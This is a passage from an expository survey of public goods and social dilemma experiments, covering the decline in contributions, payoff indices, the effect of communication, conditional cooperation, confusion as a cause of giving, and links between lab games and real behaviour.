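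More than three-quarters of the participants who were not economists thought a fair person would contribute about half their tokens or more. Those who held this view and also said fairness had mattered to their decision gave the most. More than a third of the economists either refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify.

Ledyard criticises the experiment for deceiving its participants, since the groups really had four members and some students may have suspected this. He also points out that keeping the tokens was not quite a dominant choice, because the fund paid out in steps of 2,000 tokens and a single token that completed a step would earn its owner 55 cents. But nobody could tell how close the total was to the next step. If a token had a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing one, it was worth less than a thirtieth of a cent to its owner on average.

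### Payoffs and the decline over rounds

Most of Marwell and Ames's participants decided only once, and economists who doubted the results wondered what people would do with more practice. In an experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985), most groups had ten members. The groups achieved 50 per cent of the greatest possible gain in the first round but only 9 per cent by the fifth.

The decline depends on the return to each contributor. Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) had groups of four and ten play ten rounds, with each member receiving either 30 or 75 cents for every dollar contributed. Ledyard reports the average contributions.

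| Return per dollar | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 43% | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| 75 cents | 60% | 67% | 57% | 58% |

A player loses 70 cents on each dollar contributed at the lower return and 25 cents at the higher one, so a selfish player would contribute nothing in either case. Contributions fell by more than half at the lower return but hardly at all at the higher one.

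Goehring and Kahan (1976), in *The Uniform N-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that payoffs affect how often people cooperate in the binary game. Sixty volunteers, in groups of three, each played one of five games 150 times for points that they later exchanged for cash. All five games were dilemmas with parallel payoff lines, but they differed on Goehring and Kahan's index of competitiveness. The share of cooperative choices was strongly related to this index.

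Rapoport's index for the two-player game shows the idea. It is (R − P)/(T − S), the gain from mutual cooperation as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A natural version for many players is

[C(N) − D(0)] / [D(N − 1) − C(1)].

This ratio is one third in the chip game and about 0.10 in Dawes's ten-player game, where universal cooperation brings each player $20 and the best and worst payoffs are $196 apart. In the public goods game, where each dollar contributed returns a dollars to every player, the ratio is (Na − 1)/[1 + (N − 2)a]. This formula gives the following values for the 1984 experiment.

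| Group size and return | Index | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 players, 30 cents | 0.13 | 19% |
| 10 players, 30 cents | 0.59 | 33% |
| 4 players, 75 cents | 0.80 | 57% |
| 10 players, 75 cents | 0.93 | 59% |

The index ranks all four averages correctly, but it is only a rough guide, since contributions barely differ between the last two cases and jump between the middle two. *Cooperative choice in the N-person dilemma situation* (Komorita, Sweeney and Kravitz, 1980) tested an index model in three experiments and found two serious problems. The index may work only when the payoff lines are parallel, and because it gives one number for the whole game, it cannot explain why cooperation changes as people play.

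Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 linear public goods experiments put the average contribution at about 38 per cent and confirmed that people contribute more when the return is higher. Most of those experiments had several rounds. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no such effect when people made only one decision. The difference may arise because players who expect more rounds contribute to encourage the others, which costs them less when the return is high.

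### The effect of talking

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) tested the effect of communication with 284 people in 40 groups, most of which had eight members. Each person chose once, in secret, whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator received $2.50 and a defector $12, and everyone paid a fine of $1.50 for each defector in the group. In a group of eight, each person would get $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, but a person always earned $8 more by defecting than by cooperating.

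| What the group did before choosing | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Talked for ten minutes about an unrelated subject | 32% |
| Discussed the dilemma | 72% |
| Discussed the dilemma, then each said publicly what they would do | 71% |

Letting participants get to know one another for ten minutes made no difference to cooperation, but letting them discuss the choice more than doubled it. Public promises did not raise it further. Everyone promised to cooperate, as someone planning to defect would also do, so participants could not tell from the promises whom to trust.

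Even after a discussion, cooperators usually did badly. If six of the eight cooperated, they lost 50 cents each while the two defectors made $9 each. At least seven had to cooperate before the cooperators gained anything. No one had to pay out of their own pocket. Participants shared their winnings with three friends who were playing in other groups, and half of the groups played under a rule that turned losses into zeros. Ledyard notes that this rule changed the incentives, because a person who expected everyone else to defect could then cooperate for free. But cooperation was about the same with and without the rule.

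Participants took the game seriously. Some became tearful or asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had betrayed them. In one trial group where everyone's choices were revealed, the three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone. The experimenters decided not to use groups of friends, in case the game damaged their friendships.

Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of experiments found that communication had a large positive effect on cooperation. The effect was stronger face to face than in writing, and stronger in larger groups. When Phillip Bonacich let groups of five talk, 93 per cent of choices were cooperative in one study and 94 per cent in another, though he had no silent groups for comparison.

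It is less clear why talking works, since it doesn't change the payoffs. Dawes thinks it makes people aware of moral considerations that they might otherwise overlook. In an experiment that supports this, he and his colleagues read a 938-word sermon about ethics, exploitation and whales to people who were not allowed to speak. The listeners cooperated about as often as people who had discussed the dilemma. But Dawes admits that the sermon combined logic, emotion and social pressure, and that the listeners could tell what the experimenters wanted.

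Talking may also lead people to expect cooperation from others. In three studies that asked participants what they expected, those who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Expectations should not matter to people who care only about money, because when the payoff lines are parallel, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the others do. But the correlation does not show which comes first, because people who have already decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them.

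### People who cooperate if others do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how people's contributions depend on what others give. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. The students first chose how much to contribute. They then filled in a table with the amount they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, the experimenters picked one member at random and calculated the payments from that person's table and the amounts the other three had first chosen, so filling in the table carelessly could cost money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

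A selfish player would have written zero in all 21 rows, and 13 students (about 30 per cent) did. Half the students were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when the others gave more. Another 14 per cent matched the others up to about half of their tokens and gave less beyond that. Only four students matched the others exactly at every level, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others.

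The monetary payoffs these students faced formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. But someone who would rather contribute than free ride when the others contribute has the preferences of a player in an assurance game, and needs only to trust the others to contribute. A review by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk (2018) combined 17 studies that used the same method, with more than 7,000 participants. About 60 per cent were conditional cooperators and about 20 per cent were free riders.

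A mixture of this kind can explain why contributions decline. Suppose a group has one free rider and three people who each match the average that the other members gave in the previous round. These three each give 10 tokens in the first round. Each sees two others giving 10 and one giving nothing, an average of 6.7, so each gives 6.7 in the second round. Their contributions keep falling by a third every round, to about 0.3 tokens in the tenth, although three of the four players were willing to cooperate throughout. If they give slightly less than the average, as most of the Zurich students did, contributions fall faster.

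In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested this account by having the same people fill in a table and play repeated rounds. They concluded that imperfect matching drives the decline, and that everyone in a group is likely to end up free riding even when most members are not selfish.

Some evidence does not fit conditional cooperation. Marwell and Ames told three sets of 16 students that their group had contributed 7, 48 or 88 per cent of its tokens in an initial stage, and then let them invest whatever they had left. They ended up contributing 43, 50 and 44 per cent respectively. The samples were small and the students had already committed some tokens, but conditional cooperators should have reacted more than this. Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic experiments and found evidence that people dislike inequality, but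 little evidence of matching, altruism or pleasure in giving.

### Kindness or confusion

Another explanation is that many players misunderstand the game. In the standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes an experiment in which Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues reversed the incentives, so that contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. Many people still kept some of their money, which suggests that players avoid extreme choices whether the incentives favor contributing nothing or everything.

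In 1995 the economist James Andreoni tried to measure how much cooperation came from confusion. He paid some players according to how their earnings ranked within their group, so they competed for fixed prizes and had nothing to gain by helping one another. Some contributed anyway, presumably by mistake. Andreoni estimated that about three-quarters of people in the standard game cooperated, and that about half of these were confused while the rest understood the incentives and chose to be kind.

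Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) told participants that the other members of their group were computers whose contributions were fixed in advance. Nobody could be kind to a computer or persuade it to contribute more. Participants gave about half as much as people gave with human partners, so Houser and Kurzban also attributed about half of cooperation to confusion.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, applied the same test to the contribution tables. People playing with computers divided into the same types as people playing with one another, including conditional cooperators who matched the computers' contributions. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, two studies found that about 50 per cent of people were conditional cooperators even with computers, and that these people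 were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. A person who wrongly believes that the best contribution depends on what the others give will fill in a table of contributions that rise with the others', even if they don't care about fairness.

If people start out confused, contributions may fall because they learn from experience that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 published games. Contributions fell faster in games where a player's own contribution had more influence on their payoff, which made the cost easier to notice. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated two kinds of information that players usually receive together. Among 616 Swiss participants, contributions fell more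 when people saw their own payoffs, but seeing what others gave had little effect.

Learning doesn't explain everything either. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had very little information, and found that simple learning could not reproduce the usual pattern. Contributions also jump back up when the experimenter unexpectedly announces another set of rounds, which is strange if players have just learned that giving costs them money. The University of Trento's *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the jump to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), Palfrey and Prisbrey gave players a new random value for their money after every round. They saw much more free riding than usual and almost no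 decline in contributions, perhaps because players had to rethink their incentives each time.

The simplest way to test whether people contribute out of confusion is to tell them which choice earns them the most. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, explained to about half of their 93 students that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and why. In the ten-round game that followed, these students gave 7.5 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 9.1 for the rest. About two-thirds of them were conditional cooperators, a slightly larger share than among the others. The difference in contributions was not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably have detected only a gap of about 3.4 tokens or more. It therefore leaves room for a moderate effect of confusion, but it is strong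 evidence against the view that people contribute only because nobody has told them how to make the most money.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants until they answered every practice question correctly. The participants then gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that concern for others explains most cooperation with humans, and suggest that those who gave to computers were following social norms.

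Two replies appeared within months. In one, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 per cent of the trained participants in one of the two experiments still got an older test question wrong. The question was whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others give. Wang and colleagues prefer their own question, about the best contribution when the others have given 30 units. Only about 4 per cent got that one wrong. The older question tests understanding more thoroughly, because someone can correctly answer "nothing" for 30 units and still think the answer would be different for 50.

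In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so they could not show that training had reduced confusion. They add that confusion doesn't always inflate cooperation, because people who want to cooperate could give too little if they are mistaken about what is best for the group. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answer that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

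The evidence supports both generosity and confusion as explanations for cooperation. People give more to humans than to computers, and many keep giving after hearing that it costs them money, so they are not all confused. But many also give to computers and fail questions about the payoffs, so experimenters cannot assume that every contribution is generous. Andreoni, and Houser and Kurzban, estimate that confusion accounts for about half of cooperation. This is plausible for their experiments, though the share probably varies with the instructions.

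### Differences between countries

Studies that run the same experiment in several places often find large differences. In the 16-city study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, average contributions in the rounds without punishment ranged from about a quarter of the players' money in Melbourne to more than half in Copenhagen. Martin Kocher and colleagues (2008) used contribution tables with 36 students in each of three countries. About 81 per cent of the Americans were conditional cooperators, compared with 44 per cent of the Austrians and 42 per cent of the Japanese.

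Small samples of students may reveal more about particular universities than about countries. In 2022 Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues combined 1,506 studies of social dilemmas from 70 societies. After allowing for differences in study design, they found that cooperation varied very little between societies. The quality of a country's institutions, its religion and its general level of trust did not explain the remaining variation. Most of these experiments involved strangers who could not punish one another, and cities in the 16-city study differed more when players could do so.

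### From the laboratory to unions and emissions

Dawes called these experiments "lousy simulations" of the dilemmas that most concern people. A few students playing for small sums share a culture and can often talk to each other, whereas millions of drivers cannot hold a discussion. He considered the experiments useful for testing ideas about what makes people cooperate, but not for predicting how many people will.

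To test whether people behave the same way in games and in real life, researchers can measure both in the same people. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied people who fish on a lake in Brazil. Those who contributed more in a public goods game used nets with a wider mesh and shrimp traps with bigger holes, which let young animals escape. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more young trees, partly because these members spent more time on patrol. Good management may also have made people more cooperative, since those who live beside a well-run forest could learn to trust their neighbours.

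Other studies have found little connection between choices in games and behavior outside them. Maarten Voors and colleagues (2012) found no meaningful link in Sierra Leone between villagers' contributions in a game and their contributions to a real community project. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that behavior in several games explained very little of people's everyday decisions, such as whether to donate or help a stranger. A single choice in a game is a noisy measure of character, so even a real connection would produce only a weak correlation.

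Timo Goeschl and colleagues (2020) had people play a public goods game and also decide how much of their money to spend on reducing carbon dioxide. The two decisions were not correlated when the game had the usual payoffs. They were clearly correlated, especially among students, when the experimenters changed the game to resemble the climate decision more closely. A standard game in which a contributor gets back 40 cents per dollar may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when each person gets back almost nothing.

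A workplace is closer to the conditions in which people cooperated most. Workers can discuss whether to join a union, they know one another, and they would enjoy some of the benefits together, like the students who gave 84 per cent for their dormitory floor. But workers pay union dues for years, whereas those students made only one decision.

Results from students are an even weaker guide to governments and large firms, which have advisers to work out the payoffs. If confusion accounts for half of the cooperation in the laboratory, well-informed players may cooperate less than students do. Public opinion can still influence governments. In a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found that 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but that people greatly underestimated how many others would. Conditional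 cooperators might be willing to do more if they learned the true figure, though the survey may overstate people's willingness to give because respondents did not have to pay.
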